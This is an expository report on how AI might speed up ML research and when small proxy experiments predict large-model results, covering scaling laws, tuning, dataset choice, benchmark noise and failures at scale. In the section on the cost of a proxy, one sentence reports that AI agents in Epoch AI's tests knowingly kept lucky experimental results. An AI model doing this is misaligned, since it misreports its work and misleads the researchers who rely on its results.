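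| 5 minutes | 2 hours 55 minutes | 40 minutes | 4.4 |
| 1 hour, including the queue | 7 hours 30 minutes | 5 hours 15 minutes | 1.4 |

A company that counted lines of code or hours saved would record the same benefit in both cases, although the speedups are very different.

### The missing record of loop length

None of the evidence from Anthropic measures this difference directly. Lines of code measure one product of hands-on time, staff surveys record how productive people feel, and AECI tracks the combined result of better algorithms, more compute and better data. METR's pilot with the fine-tuning script comes closer, but it counts only active hours, not waiting time.

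Two laboratories could look alike by most of these measures even if one waits much longer for each result. Suppose both start with eight machines and day-long experiments that each need an hour of hands-on work. AI cuts that hour to six minutes, and both now run ten times as many experiments. Laboratory A does this by buying more machines, and Laboratory B by making each run a tenth as long.

| | Before AI | Laboratory A | Laboratory B |
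|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | 8 | 80 | 8 |
| Length of one run | 24 hours | 24 hours | 2.4 hours |
| Experiments per day | 8 | 80 | 80 |
| Loop length | 25 hours | 24.1 hours | 2.5 hours |
| Successive loops in 30 days | 28 | 29 | 288 |

Researchers in both laboratories could truthfully report that they test ten times as many ideas. But Laboratory A can complete only one more step a month than before, while Laboratory B can complete about ten times as many steps as before. Records of compute would help distinguish them, because Laboratory A uses ten times as much compute. A real company probably does some of both, and its total compute would not show how much of each.

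Job scheduling software can record when someone submits a run, when it starts and when it ends. To measure the loop's length, a company would also need to record when a person or an agent acted on the result, and which earlier results led to each new experiment. It could then compare logs from 2024 and 2026 to see how much AI had shortened the loop and whether queues had grown. The company would have to compare runs of similar size, because it may have used its extra compute for larger experiments, which could keep the loop as long as before even if AI had made every step faster for a run of a given size.

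The logs would still not show which laboratory learned more. Laboratory B's 288 steps are more useful than Laboratory A's 29 only if B's shorter runs lead to the same decisions as day-long runs would.

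## When do small experiments predict the results of large ones?

Laboratory B relies on proxy experiments, which are small, fast experiments that researchers run to predict the results of large, slow ones. Proxies work best when the training data stays the same, the researcher has tuned the settings carefully at each size, and the aim is to predict loss. They are less reliable for choosing between datasets or predicting how well a large model will do a particular task. A reliable proxy may take hundreds of runs, but each uses little compute, and most can run at the same time.

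### Scaling laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss fell along a smooth curve as models grew. For models with ample training data, the curve was

loss = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076

where N is the number of parameters, leaving out those that represent the vocabulary. Every tenfold increase in N multiplies the loss by 0.84. By this formula, a model with 10 million parameters has a loss of 3.37 and one with 100 million has a loss of 2.83. A researcher who had trained only these two could multiply 2.83 by 0.84 and predict a loss of 2.38 for a model with a billion.

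Loss can't fall all the way to zero, because nobody can predict every next word of a text. In their 2026 study of small-scale experiments, Lourie and colleagues use a common formula that allows for this:

loss = E + A/p^a + B/d^b

Here p is the number of parameters and d the amount of training data. E is the irreducible error, the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data. The second term is the extra loss from limited model size, and the third is the extra loss from limited data. Researchers fit the five constants (E, A, B, a and b) to the results of small runs, then put in the p and d of the large run they are planning.

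Small experiments can predict the results of much larger ones. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) cites developers who accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from proxy models trained with a thousandth of the compute.

### How much tuning do small models need?

Other researchers had found that scaling laws fitted to models with fewer than about 100 million parameters were unreliable. Lourie and colleagues traced the problem mainly to badly chosen hyperparameters. They trained about 3,500 models at four sizes from 4 million to 34 million parameters, randomly choosing the learning rate (which sets how far each training step shifts the parameters), the batch size and five other hyperparameters. They fitted the law to the best results at these sizes, checked their methods on models with 67 million and 134 million parameters, and kept models with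 268 million for the final test.

The quality of the law depended on how many random configurations they tried at each size:

| Configurations per size | Resulting scaling law |
|---|---|
| 4 | Not visible |
| 16 | Too noisy to estimate reliably |
| 64 | Clearly visible, but weak at predicting larger models |
| 256 | Accurate |

Small models need this much searching because few configurations work well for them. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of random configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random tries therefore have a 28% chance of finding at least one such configuration at the smaller size and a 73% chance at the larger. An accurate law requires results much closer to the best than 0.1 bits. The final law's typical error on the 268-million-parameter models was only about 0.0045 bits per character.

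The number of hyperparameters that effectively matter also falls as models grow, eventually to one. If random variation between runs is small, the gap between the best result found and the best possible result shrinks roughly in proportion to M^(−2/γ), where M is the number of runs and γ is the effective number of hyperparameters. If 100 runs are enough to tune two effective hyperparameters, tuning one would take about 14 runs and tuning three would take about 858.

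Other choices had less effect on whether a law appeared. How researchers count parameters hardly mattered. Gradually lowering the learning rate at the end of training made the law far more precise, but the law was recognisable without it.

Earlier evidence also suggested that tuning matters. Ivgi, Carmon and Berant (2022), in *Scaling Laws Under the Microscope*, fitted scaling laws to small models' scores on a reading-comprehension test. The law explained 83% of the variation in scores when they used settings borrowed from a larger model, and 99.8% when they tuned each model size separately.

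### The normalization test

Lourie and colleagues tried their method on whether language models should apply normalization before or after each block of computation, a question that had taken the field nearly three years to resolve. Normalization layers keep the numbers passing through a model within a steady range. The original 2017 transformer applied normalization after each block (post-norm), while later models applied it before (pre-norm). Researchers eventually settled on pre-norm, helped by a theoretical analysis in 2020.

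The new comparison used 1,151 post-norm models and 384 pre-norm models, with 4 million, 34 million or 134 million parameters. Lourie and colleagues fitted scaling laws to the two smaller sizes and tested them on the largest. They also checked:

1. whether the random search had come close to the best settings;
2. whether tuning became easier as models grew;
3. whether models with equal loss had similar scores on simple tasks, whichever design they used;
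4. whether the scaling law predicted the loss of the largest models.

Both designs passed the third check. On the other checks, pre-norm did well, but post-norm was harder to tune even with three times as many tries. Pre-norm also improved faster with scale over the sizes tested.

The extrapolation was less clear because it depended on how the irreducible error was fitted. Post-norm appeared to overtake pre-norm at some size beyond those tested when each design's law had its own irreducible error, but pre-norm stayed ahead when the two laws shared one. At very large sizes the other two terms of the formula almost vanish, so comparing two designs means comparing their estimated irreducible errors, and small runs give little information about those.

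For example, suppose the loss is 3.50 in a small run and 2.50 in a run with ten times the compute. Two laws with different irreducible errors can both fit these results exactly:

| Compute relative to the smallest run | Predicted loss if E = 1.5 | Predicted loss if E = 1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| 10 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 100 | 2.00 | 2.06 |
| 1,000 | 1.75 | 1.86 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.53 | 1.71 |

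A precise third result would show which law is right, but noise can hide a difference of 0.06. When Lourie and colleagues fitted laws to separate samples of runs at the same four sizes, the laws agreed near the data, but their predictions increasingly differed beyond it. They therefore chose pre-norm based on the whole pattern of results, including how hard each design was to tune, and gave little weight to the predicted loss at very large sizes.

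This result is encouraging, but the researchers already knew the answer. A harder test would be to predict the winner on an open question and then train the large models to check the prediction.

### Carrying settings to larger models

After choosing a design, researchers still need good settings for the large run. The best learning rate usually falls as a model grows, so copying the small model's value can ruin the large run. Hyperparameter transfer avoids this by adjusting the settings by fixed rules as the model grows, so that the best base value stays the same. Under μP, a widely used set of such rules, doubling a model's width halves the learning rate of its inner layers.

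*Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues, 2025) explains why settings tuned on a small model can work on a large one. If two models of different sizes both behave much like the same infinitely large model, they should have nearly the same best settings. With the wrong rules for adjusting a model to its size, the signals inside it may grow out of control as it widens, or its layers may stop learning useful features.

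Researchers tuned a model with 50 million parameters on 1.6 billion tokens, then used its settings, without further tuning, for a run with about 600 times the compute. They also tried giving each of 13 kinds of component its own settings. At the small size, a model with uniform settings needed 2.3 times as much training to reach the same loss as one with separate settings. The separate settings also worked at the large size, but there they made training only 1.32 times faster.

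Rules for model size are also not enough if the batch size or the length of training changes. Mlodozeniec and colleagues recommend a rule that doubles the learning rate when the batch size quadruples. Without such a correction, the best learning rate for small batches was wrong for large ones.

Researchers can instead fit a formula to the best settings themselves. One such formula, Step Law, gives the best learning rate as

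1.79 × N^(−0.713) × D^0.307

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Its developers fitted it to models with between 59 million and 1 billion parameters. Romanyukov, Novikov and colleagues (2026), in *Does Step Law Transfer to Small-Scale Language Models?*, tested it on models with 0.25 million to 2 million. A formula of the same shape still fitted, but the original constants gave learning rates about four times too high. The models also had a smaller vocabulary and trained on simple short stories, so size may not explain the whole error. Still, a formula fitted only to tiny models could be just as wrong for large ones.

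### Choosing between datasets

The normalization study kept the training data fixed, but developers also use small models to choose data. They usually train one small model on each candidate dataset and assume that the dataset that gives the best small model will also be best for a large one.

Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, measured how often small experiments predict the results of larger ones. They trained 1,050 models on 25 datasets, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random starting points for each combination. This took about 820,000 H100 GPU-hours. For every pair of datasets, they checked whether the small models' results correctly predicted which dataset gave better results at 1 billion parameters. They call the share of correct predictions decision accuracy, and guessing would give 50%.

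Magnusson and colleagues used models with 150 million parameters to predict which of two datasets would produce the better 1-billion-parameter model. Across the 300 possible pairs of 25 datasets, the predictions were right about 80% of the time and used roughly 2% of the compute of the large models. Fitting scaling laws across several sizes did no better for the same compute, in any of the eight versions tested. This is surprising, because a comparison at one size can't show that a dataset with worse results in small models will give better results in large ones. Such reversals often appeared in the data, but it was hard to distinguish real ones from noise. The largest models tested were far below frontier scale, so the 80% may not apply to a jump from 1 billion parameters to a frontier model.

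Poor tuning can also distort these comparisons. Data teams often train every small model with identical settings to be fair, but the best settings differ between datasets. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained models with 125 million parameters on two versions of a dataset, one with more duplicates removed than the other. Slightly increasing the learning rate reversed which version looked better.

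Tuning every small model separately would solve this but take a lot of compute. Wang and colleagues found that less compute is needed if all the small models are trained with a learning rate at least 30 times lower than usual. With such small steps, the result depends mainly on whether the training text pushes the model in a direction that also helps on the validation text. At higher rates, side effects of large steps can outweigh this. Across 23 datasets, the rank correlation between the small models and separately tuned models with 1 billion parameters rose above 0.95, roughly equivalent to picking the better of two datasets 90% of the time. However, these rankings were by validation loss, while Magnusson and colleagues were predicting scores on question-answering tests, which is harder.

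### Noise in the benchmark

Whether experiments on a small model lead to the right choice of dataset also depends on the benchmark. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) used the DataDecide models to test which benchmarks are reliable. It defines a benchmark's signal as the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring models, divided by the average score. Noise is how much one model's score varies between the last few saved copies from training, also relative to the average. One model's accuracy on a set of science questions varied by 1.7 percentage points near the end of training, which could easily reverse the order of two similar datasets.

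The ratio of signal to noise explained about 63% of the variation in decision accuracy across benchmarks, while neither signal nor noise predicted it well alone. A benchmark is of little use unless the models' scores differ and each score is reliable.

Researchers can improve the ratio without training any more models. They can measure how much probability the model gives to the correct answer instead of counting right answers. A model that is slightly less wrong than before then gets a better score, even if it still fails every question. The table shows the effect when models with 150 million parameters predict the ranking at 1 billion:

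| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise ratio, usual score → probability score | Decision accuracy, usual score → probability score |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 11.8 → 14.9 | 74% → 95% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 9.8 → 35.9 | 89% → 92% |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 4.2 → 8.8 | 73% → 73% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 6.1 → 25.1 | 74% → 96% |
| Minerva MATH | 1.9 → 88.6 | 51% → 90% |
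| Average score over 30 tasks | 10.0 → 31.5 | 77% → 84% |

The improvement in mathematics is less useful than it looks. Heineman and colleagues score small and large models the same way, so the 90% is the accuracy of predicting which large model will assign more probability to correct solutions, not which will solve more problems. Magnusson and colleagues used small models' probability scores to predict large models' usual scores. This raised decision accuracy from near chance to about 80% on two programming benchmarks but left it near chance on two mathematics benchmarks.

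Two other changes helped a little. With 60-million-parameter models as the proxies, averaging a model's scores over its last few saved copies raised decision accuracy on the 30-task average from 68.9% to 71.3%. Dropping the noisiest parts of MMLU, which left only 16 subjects, raised decision accuracy by 2.6 points, even though the test became much shorter.

### Predicting loss and predicting abilities

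A lower loss is useful only if it makes the model better at something. Models trained on the same data tend to have similar abilities when their losses are equal, even if their sizes and designs differ. Lourie and colleagues could therefore compare pre-norm and post-norm by loss alone. They don't expect this to work for comparing datasets, because models trained on different data can have the same loss but different abilities.

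Predicting the score on a given task is even harder. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, were too noisy, or showed no trend.

The choice of validation text can also change the conclusion. On a conversational question-answering test, one of two training datasets looked better when the researchers measured loss on web text, and the other when they measured it on program code. Results on a common-sense test followed a clean trend in one set of experiments but not in another with a slightly different setup.

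The 39% comes from one collection of models and tasks, so it is not a general success rate. It also concerns a harder problem than choosing between two datasets. A researcher can choose the better dataset without predicting either model's score, as long as small and large experiments rank the datasets in the same order.

Results from small models sometimes show whether a prediction for a larger one is likely to be accurate. Ivgi and colleagues tested nine language tasks with models from about 10,000 parameters up. On the four tasks where a scaling law closely fitted the small models' results, it predicted the score of an 85-million-parameter model to within 3%. On the other five, the errors ranged from about 1% to 18%. One task, recognising whether two sentences mean the same thing, needed a model with at least four layers before scores rose clearly above chance, so experiments on smaller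 models would have given no sign that models could do it.

*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) ranks models by how they process experts' solutions to a task, without asking the models to solve it. This could extend proxies to tasks that small models always fail, but it only ranks models and does not predict their exact scores.

### The cost of a trustworthy proxy

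Hundreds of runs sound expensive, but compute grows with the square of model size when the amount of data grows in step with the model. The table uses Lourie and colleagues' rule for comparing sizes:

| Parameters | Runs for the compute of one 1-billion-parameter run | Compute for 256 runs, in 1-billion-parameter runs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 65,536 | 0.004 |
| 8 million | 16,384 | 0.02 |
| 17 million | 4,096 | 0.06 |
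| 34 million | 1,024 | 0.25 |
| 134 million | 64 | 4 |

Trying 256 configurations at each of the four smallest sizes, which was enough to give an accurate law, takes 1,024 runs but only about a third of the compute of a single run with 1 billion parameters. The share of GPU time is higher, because very small models use GPUs less efficiently. The whole normalization study used about 4.6 times the compute of the 1-billion-parameter run, and the 256 models with 134 million parameters accounted for 4 of that 4.6.

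Researchers choose all the configurations in advance, so the runs can also go in parallel. With 256 GPUs, the search at 4 million parameters could finish within an hour.

The hands-on work is a bigger obstacle for people. If a researcher spent five minutes preparing and checking each of the 1,024 runs, the work would take 85 hours. A simple script can launch the runs, but someone still has to choose sensible ranges for the settings, restart failed jobs, notice when the search has missed the best region and decide whether the law fits. AI agents can take on much of this, and Lourie and colleagues used AI coding assistants to help implement and run some of their experiments. An agent would also need to repeat its best runs to rule out lucky results. In Epoch AI's tests, agents knowingly kept such results.

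Lourie and colleagues also worked out in theory how to divide a compute budget between sizes. Errors at the smallest and largest sizes distort an extrapolation most, so tuning matters most at those two sizes, and at the smallest it takes little compute. They have not yet tried the plan in practice.

*Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* points out that small proxy experiments alone cannot establish that a result holds at a larger scale. Researchers therefore have to test it there, however many small runs they have done. A laboratory could try hundreds of options in small parallel runs and then test the best few at successively larger sizes.

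## Which small-scale findings failed at large scale?

Some gains found in small models shrank or disappeared in larger ones, and some valuable ideas looked useless in small experiments. Many of the best-documented errors came from badly tuned small runs, so a more careful small experiment would have caught them. Problems that appear only in sufficiently deep models or with very large training batches are harder to foresee.

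### The 2020 advice on model size and data

A developer with a fixed compute budget can train a larger model on less text or a smaller model on more. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised using most of any extra compute to make the model larger. For ten times the compute, they recommended a model 5.5 times larger but only 1.8 times as much text. This advice influenced GPT-3 and several later models. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion, were both trained on 300 billion tokens of text.

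Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) overturned the advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and found that model size and training data should each grow about 3.2 times when compute grows tenfold. To test this, they used the same compute as Gopher to train Chinchilla, a model with only 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks.

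The error grows with the gap in compute between the small runs and the large one. For a thousandfold increase in compute, the 2020 rule makes the model 166 times larger and the dataset 5.8 times larger. Growing both equally would make each about 32 times larger, so the 2020 rule gives a model about five times too big.

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning-rate schedule. The 2020 study had used one long schedule for every model, so in short runs the learning rate hardly fell before training stopped. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, found that this was not the main cause. They reproduced the 2020 result with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters and then corrected one flaw at a time. In the table, the best model size grows in proportion to compute^a, so a = 0.5 means that model size and data grow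 at the same rate.

| Correction, added to those above it | Exponent a |
|---|---|
| None (the 2020 method) | 0.84 |
| Count the arithmetic in the model's last layer | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warmup for small models | 0.60 |
| Match the fall in learning rate to the length of each run | 0.57 |
| Tune the batch size and optimizer settings for each model size | 0.50 |

Kaplan and colleagues lowered their exponent from 0.88 to 0.73 to allow for the batch size, and the lower figure gives the 5.5-fold growth they recommended. For the last row of the table, Porian and colleagues kept the learning rate constant after the warmup, so the result does not depend on the schedule that Hoffmann and colleagues had blamed.

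The other flaws all distorted the results for small models most. The count of arithmetic left out the last layer, which accounted for about 10% of the total in the larger models but about 90% in the smallest. The warmup, when the learning rate gradually rises at the start of training, lasted about 1.6 billion tokens, which was longer than the whole ideal run for some small models. These models therefore seemed to need more text than they did, which made the need for text seem to grow more slowly with model size. The batches were also so large that the best small runs had only a few hundred steps.

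Porian and colleagues reproduced the 2022 answer without training any model above 901 million parameters. Researchers could have found the right answer in 2020 using small models if they had set them up properly.

Developers no longer follow the 2022 rule closely either, but for a different reason. The rule recommends training on about 20 tokens per parameter, which gives the lowest loss for a given training budget. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), developers now train some models on far more text because a smaller model is cheaper to run.

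### Optimizers whose advantage shrinks

AdamW has long been the standard optimizer for language models. Many papers have proposed replacements and reported that they train up to twice as fast, often in tests on small models. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared ten of these with AdamW, tuning each one separately. The best were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW for models with 0.1 billion parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. If AdamW needs 100 billion tokens to reach a certain loss, the best alternative needs about 71 billion for the smaller model and 91 billion for the larger one.

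Many of the claims of a twofold speedup came from comparisons with a badly tuned AdamW. Several papers had copied their settings from GPT-3. Changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW itself up to twice as fast for a 100-million-parameter model. Giving both optimizers the same settings does not make a comparison fair. One optimizer, Lion, works best with a weight decay of about 0.6, while AdamW prefers about 0.1. (Weight decay shrinks the parameters slightly at each step.)

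The shrinking advantage may also be partly due to poor tuning of the larger models. In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) adjusted the learning rate and weight decay by fixed rules as models grew. Three newer optimizers, Muon, SOAP and Shampoo, then stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With the wrong rules, the speedup quickly vanished. Wen and colleagues had tuned models of up to about 0.5 billion parameters directly, but extrapolated the settings for the 1.2-billion-parameter model.

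The two studies do not settle the question, because they also used different amounts of text. Wen and colleagues measured a speedup of 1.1 in runs with eight times as much text as the 2022 rule recommends, while Qiu and colleagues aimed for the best balance of model size and data. Qiu and colleagues also calculate that a 2% difference in loss can correspond to a 40% difference in compute, so a small tuning error can create or hide a speedup of 1.4.

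Later results from much larger models favour the newer optimizers. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA compared optimizers on models with up to 72 billion parameters, about 8 billion of them active for each token. Muon and SOAP consistently beat AdamW. They also kept working well with batches of up to 100 million tokens, while AdamW got worse, so a test with small batches would miss this advantage.

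In the same experiment, poor tuning can exaggerate a gain while small model size hides part of it. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) proposed weakening Muon's weight decay as the learning rate falls. With the same settings for both versions, the new one reached the same loss up to 30% faster in models of up to 930 million parameters. *Tune the Baseline First* (Xin, 2026) tested the idea on a single GPU with tiny models. At the smallest size, the new version reduced compute by a factor of 1.52 with shared settings, but by only 1.03 after Xin tuned both versions.

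But the advantage that survived tuning grew with model size. The table gives the difference in loss between the two versions, in bits per byte of text:

| Active parameters | Difference with shared settings | Difference after tuning both | Share that survives tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 million | 0.0350 | 0.0036 | 10% |
| 3.9 million | 0.0311 | 0.0040 | 13% |
| 15 million | 0.0241 | 0.0051 | 21% |

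A researcher who looked only at the shared settings would greatly overrate the idea and conclude that its benefit shrinks as models grow. Someone who tuned carefully, but only at the smallest size, might discard an idea that is more useful in larger models. The trend is based on three sizes, with one run per setting at the larger two. Xin's models are also far smaller than those in the original paper, so the results do not show how much of the 30% was real.

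Xin also tried to predict the best settings for the largest size from the two smaller ones. The predictions were 1.3 to 1.5 times too high, which raised the loss by up to 0.002, a large increase when the whole advantage is 0.005.

### Changes to the transformer

Researchers have proposed many changes to the transformer, but few have become standard. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang, Chung and colleagues, 2021) reimplemented many of them in a single codebase and found that most brought no meaningful improvement. The standard model had 223 million parameters, and most of the others matched its size or compute, so the result shows whether gains carry over to new code and tasks rather than to larger models. Most of the changes that helped were minor, made the model bigger or slower, or had been developed in the codebase used for the tests.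 This suggests that some published gains depended on details of the original code.

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise at Tencent with 19 newer changes, then tested some of them at a larger size. They first trained each version with 1.2 billion parameters and the same settings, and compared average scores on 12 benchmarks. Six changes appeared to help, six appeared to hurt, and seven made no difference beyond random variation. With 19 comparisons, chance alone is likely to produce at least one apparent success or failure. After correcting for this, they found only two clear improvements, Softpick and HybridNorm.

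HybridNorm then failed at 3 billion parameters. It applies normalization before the attention part of each layer but after the feed-forward part. Designs that normalize afterward, called post-norm, are known to let signals grow as they pass through more layers. The 1.2-billion-parameter model had 24 layers and trained normally, while the larger one had 28 and broke down. All three random starts failed between steps 2,800 and 3,500, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. Other settings might have prevented the failure, but Zhao and colleagues deliberately did not retune. Lourie and colleagues found post-norm models difficult to tune at only 4 million parameters, which suggests that small runs can give some warning.

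Small runs were more reliable for separating helpful changes from harmful ones than for finding the best one. Of the changes that finished training at 3 billion parameters, all seven that had scored above the standard model at 1.2 billion did so again, and the two clear failures remained far behind. But the best of the seven at 3 billion had ranked only seventh at 1.2 billion, and Softpick fell from first to sixth. Zhao and colleagues trained most of the larger models only once, so the new ranking is uncertain too.

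The same study shows that loss can be a poor guide to a design's value. Replacing softmax, the usual way of weighting earlier words, with a simpler function raised loss by only 2.4% but lowered the average benchmark score by 16 percentage points. Two other changes each lowered the score by about 6 points, although one raised loss by 3% and the other by 13%. These results are exceptions, since models trained on the same data usually have similar abilities when their losses are equal. Researchers who measured only loss in a small experiment could have kept a bad design.

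### Failures that begin at a certain size

Some problems are absent or harmless in small models but become serious over a narrow range of sizes. An early example came from compressing models by storing each number with 8 bits instead of 16, which halves the memory they need. In 2022, Tim Dettmers and colleagues found that simple 8-bit compression worked well in small models but badly damaged those with about 6.7 billion parameters or more. In the larger models, a few internal values were far bigger than the rest.

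These outliers matter because 8 bits allow only about 255 evenly spaced levels. If the largest value is 1, the levels are 0.008 apart. If it is 60, they are 0.47 apart, and a value of 0.2 rounds to zero. Dettmers and colleagues solved the problem by keeping the outliers at higher precision. They also found that outliers spread more smoothly when plotted against a model's prediction error than against its size. The change was therefore less sudden than it seemed, and someone tracking outliers in smaller models might have predicted it.

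A more recent case is Hyper-Connections, a change to the transformer design. In an ordinary transformer, each layer adds its output to a signal that otherwise passes through unchanged. Hyper-Connections splits this signal into several streams and lets the model learn how to mix them at every layer. This improves results, but in *mHC*, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek found that it made a 27-billion-parameter model unstable, with the loss suddenly rising at around step 12,000.

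The cause was repeated amplification. If each layer makes the signal 10% stronger, the signal grows about tenfold over 24 layers but 156-fold over 53. In the DeepSeek model, amplification across layers peaked at about 3,000, when it should have stayed near 1. Xie and colleagues restricted the mixing so that it preserves the signal's average strength. Training then became stable and took only 6.7% longer.

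DeepSeek's solution needed another correction in a larger model. *Motif 3* (2026), a report by Motif Technologies, describes a model with 314 billion parameters and 53 layers that used DeepSeek's design. Another part of the design could still multiply each layer's output by up to 2, and large outliers built up as the signal passed through the layers. The developers started with the limit at 2, because the original design worked well early in training, and gradually lowered it to 1.

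Model size alone does not determine when such a problem appears. Zhao and colleagues' simplified version of Hyper-Connections broke down at only 3 billion parameters and had already scored below the standard model at 1.2 billion.

Problems can also appear only above a certain batch size. Khona and colleagues found that the optimizer SOAP became unstable with large batches, which tests with small batches would not have revealed. They traced the instability to SOAP's use of outdated information about the direction of recent updates. Refreshing this information at every step and estimating it with a better method removed the sudden rises in loss.

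Other failures come from combining parts that seem sound individually. The *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) describes a model, based on a 7-billion-parameter design, whose attention scores kept growing during training. Matched tests pointed to a conflict between the Muon optimizer and the model's normalization. Muon updates all the attention heads (parts that each capture different relationships in the text) together, but the normalization limited only their combined size, so a few heads could dominate. Normalizing each head separately stopped the growth.

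Problems that appear late in training also make each experiment longer. If a training step takes two seconds, a researcher has to wait 6 hours 40 minutes to see whether a change prevents a failure at step 12,000. For a failure at step 3,000, the wait would be 1 hour 40 minutes.

### Valuable ideas that small tests miss

The reverse error, dismissing an idea at small scale that would help at large scale, is harder to document because researchers rarely return to an idea that looked useless. One known example is multi-query attention, from 2019. While a language model generates text, it keeps a record of every earlier token, normally with a separate copy for each attention head. Multi-query attention lets all the heads share one copy. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) explains that researchers first tested the method mainly on small models that had memory to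 spare, so its benefits were not obvious. The method later became important in larger models such as Google's PaLM.

The table shows the memory needed for two hypothetical models, with each number stored in 2 bytes. Each head stores two kinds of information about each token, and each kind takes 64 numbers in the small model and 128 in the large one.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Layers and heads per layer | 12 and 12 | 80 and 64 |
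| Length of text | 1,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
| Memory with separate copies | 37 megabytes | 262 gigabytes |
| Memory with one shared copy | 3 megabytes | 4 gigabytes |

Saving 34 megabytes hardly matters, but 262 gigabytes is more than three times the memory of an 80-gigabyte H100. An experiment that measured only training loss would miss this benefit at any model size, because multi-query attention does not make training more efficient. But the calculation in the table requires no training, so a researcher who had asked what would limit a much larger model could have predicted the benefit.

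Other innovations improve training much more in large runs than in small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) compared a modern transformer with an LSTM, an older kind of language model. The LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute to match the loss of a transformer trained with 10^15 arithmetic operations, and 26 times as much to match one trained with 3 × 10^16.

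Extending the trend to 10^23 operations gives a gain of more than 20,000-fold. Most of it came from the move to transformers and from the better balance of model size and data introduced in 2022. The other innovations tested contributed little, and their benefit did not grow with scale. It makes sense that the benefit of better balance grows with scale, because the error in the 2020 rule also grows with compute.

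The factor of 20,000 is very uncertain because the trend could change anywhere beyond the range of the experiments. None of them used more than 10^18 operations, and those with LSTMs used fewer than 10^17, so the estimate extends the trend by at least five orders of magnitude.

Josephson's team reached a similar conclusion by reviewing past research and running tests with a 165-million-parameter model. Together, three innovations that help at all sizes made the small model about 3.5 times as efficient. The team estimated that the largest scale-dependent innovations, above all the transformer, bring gains of 10 to 50 times or more in large models. Josephson concludes that progress depends heavily on access to compute, because researchers need it to find and confirm the most valuable ideas. But his team ran experiments at only one size and relied mainly on earlier studies to decide which innovations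 depend on scale.

Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that some scale-dependent innovations are easier to detect than Josephson implies. An H100 working at a tenth of its full speed performs 10^15 operations in about ten seconds and 3 × 10^16 in about five minutes, so even very short runs would show the transformer's lead and its growth. If the same trend holds at smaller scales, the lead disappears at around 10^13 operations, so a small enough test could still miss it. The comparison also uses a modern transformer with years of improvements, and the first version may not have had such a clear lead.

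Davidson observes that algorithms kept improving as near-frontier experiments became scarcer, which also suggests that smaller experiments can reveal useful ideas. Josephson answers that leading companies' "small" experiments may now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, which could be enough to show gains that depend on scale. If so, researchers can avoid most frontier runs but still need experiments far larger than those with Lourie and colleagues' smallest models.

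### Which causes could a small experiment catch?

The cases fall into four main groups by cause, plus innovations whose benefit grows steadily with scale.

| Cause | Examples | Could a better small experiment catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Poor tuning | The 2020 advice on size and data; exaggerated optimizer speedups | Usually, by tuning every method at every size |
| A changed bottleneck | Multi-query attention; AdamW with very large batches | Often, by calculating or imitating the limits of a large run |
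| A threshold effect | Outliers that disturb compression; HybridNorm; Hyper-Connections | Sometimes, by tracking signals inside the model as it grows |
| A different data regime | Optimizers that do better or worse with more text per parameter | Usually, by matching the conditions of the large run |
| A benefit that grows with scale | Transformers compared with LSTMs | Often, if the benefit is already visible and researchers compare several sizes |

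The data regime covers how much text a model sees per parameter and how often the text repeats. Wen and colleagues found that Muon was the best optimizer at about 20 tokens per parameter, but the optimizers SOAP and Kron overtook it at 160. A developer who tests optimizers with the standard amount of text could therefore choose the wrong one for a small model that will train on far more. Repetition affects the best settings too. Xin trained models of every size on the web text once and on the code and mathematics four times. If the text had repeated less often for the small models than for the large ones, the settings that worked best on the small models would have done too little to prevent memorisation in the large ones.

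Researchers can often match these conditions without training a large model. They can train a small model on as many tokens per parameter as a large one, and repeat the text equally often. But the small run then takes longer, because training a model on 160 tokens per parameter instead of 20 takes eight times as much compute.

Stopping runs early can also discard the better method. Wen and colleagues found that the loss curves of two optimizers can cross several times as the learning rate falls, so the one ahead halfway through may finish behind. An AI agent could avoid this by giving each short run its own complete learning-rate schedule instead of judging a long run by its first part.

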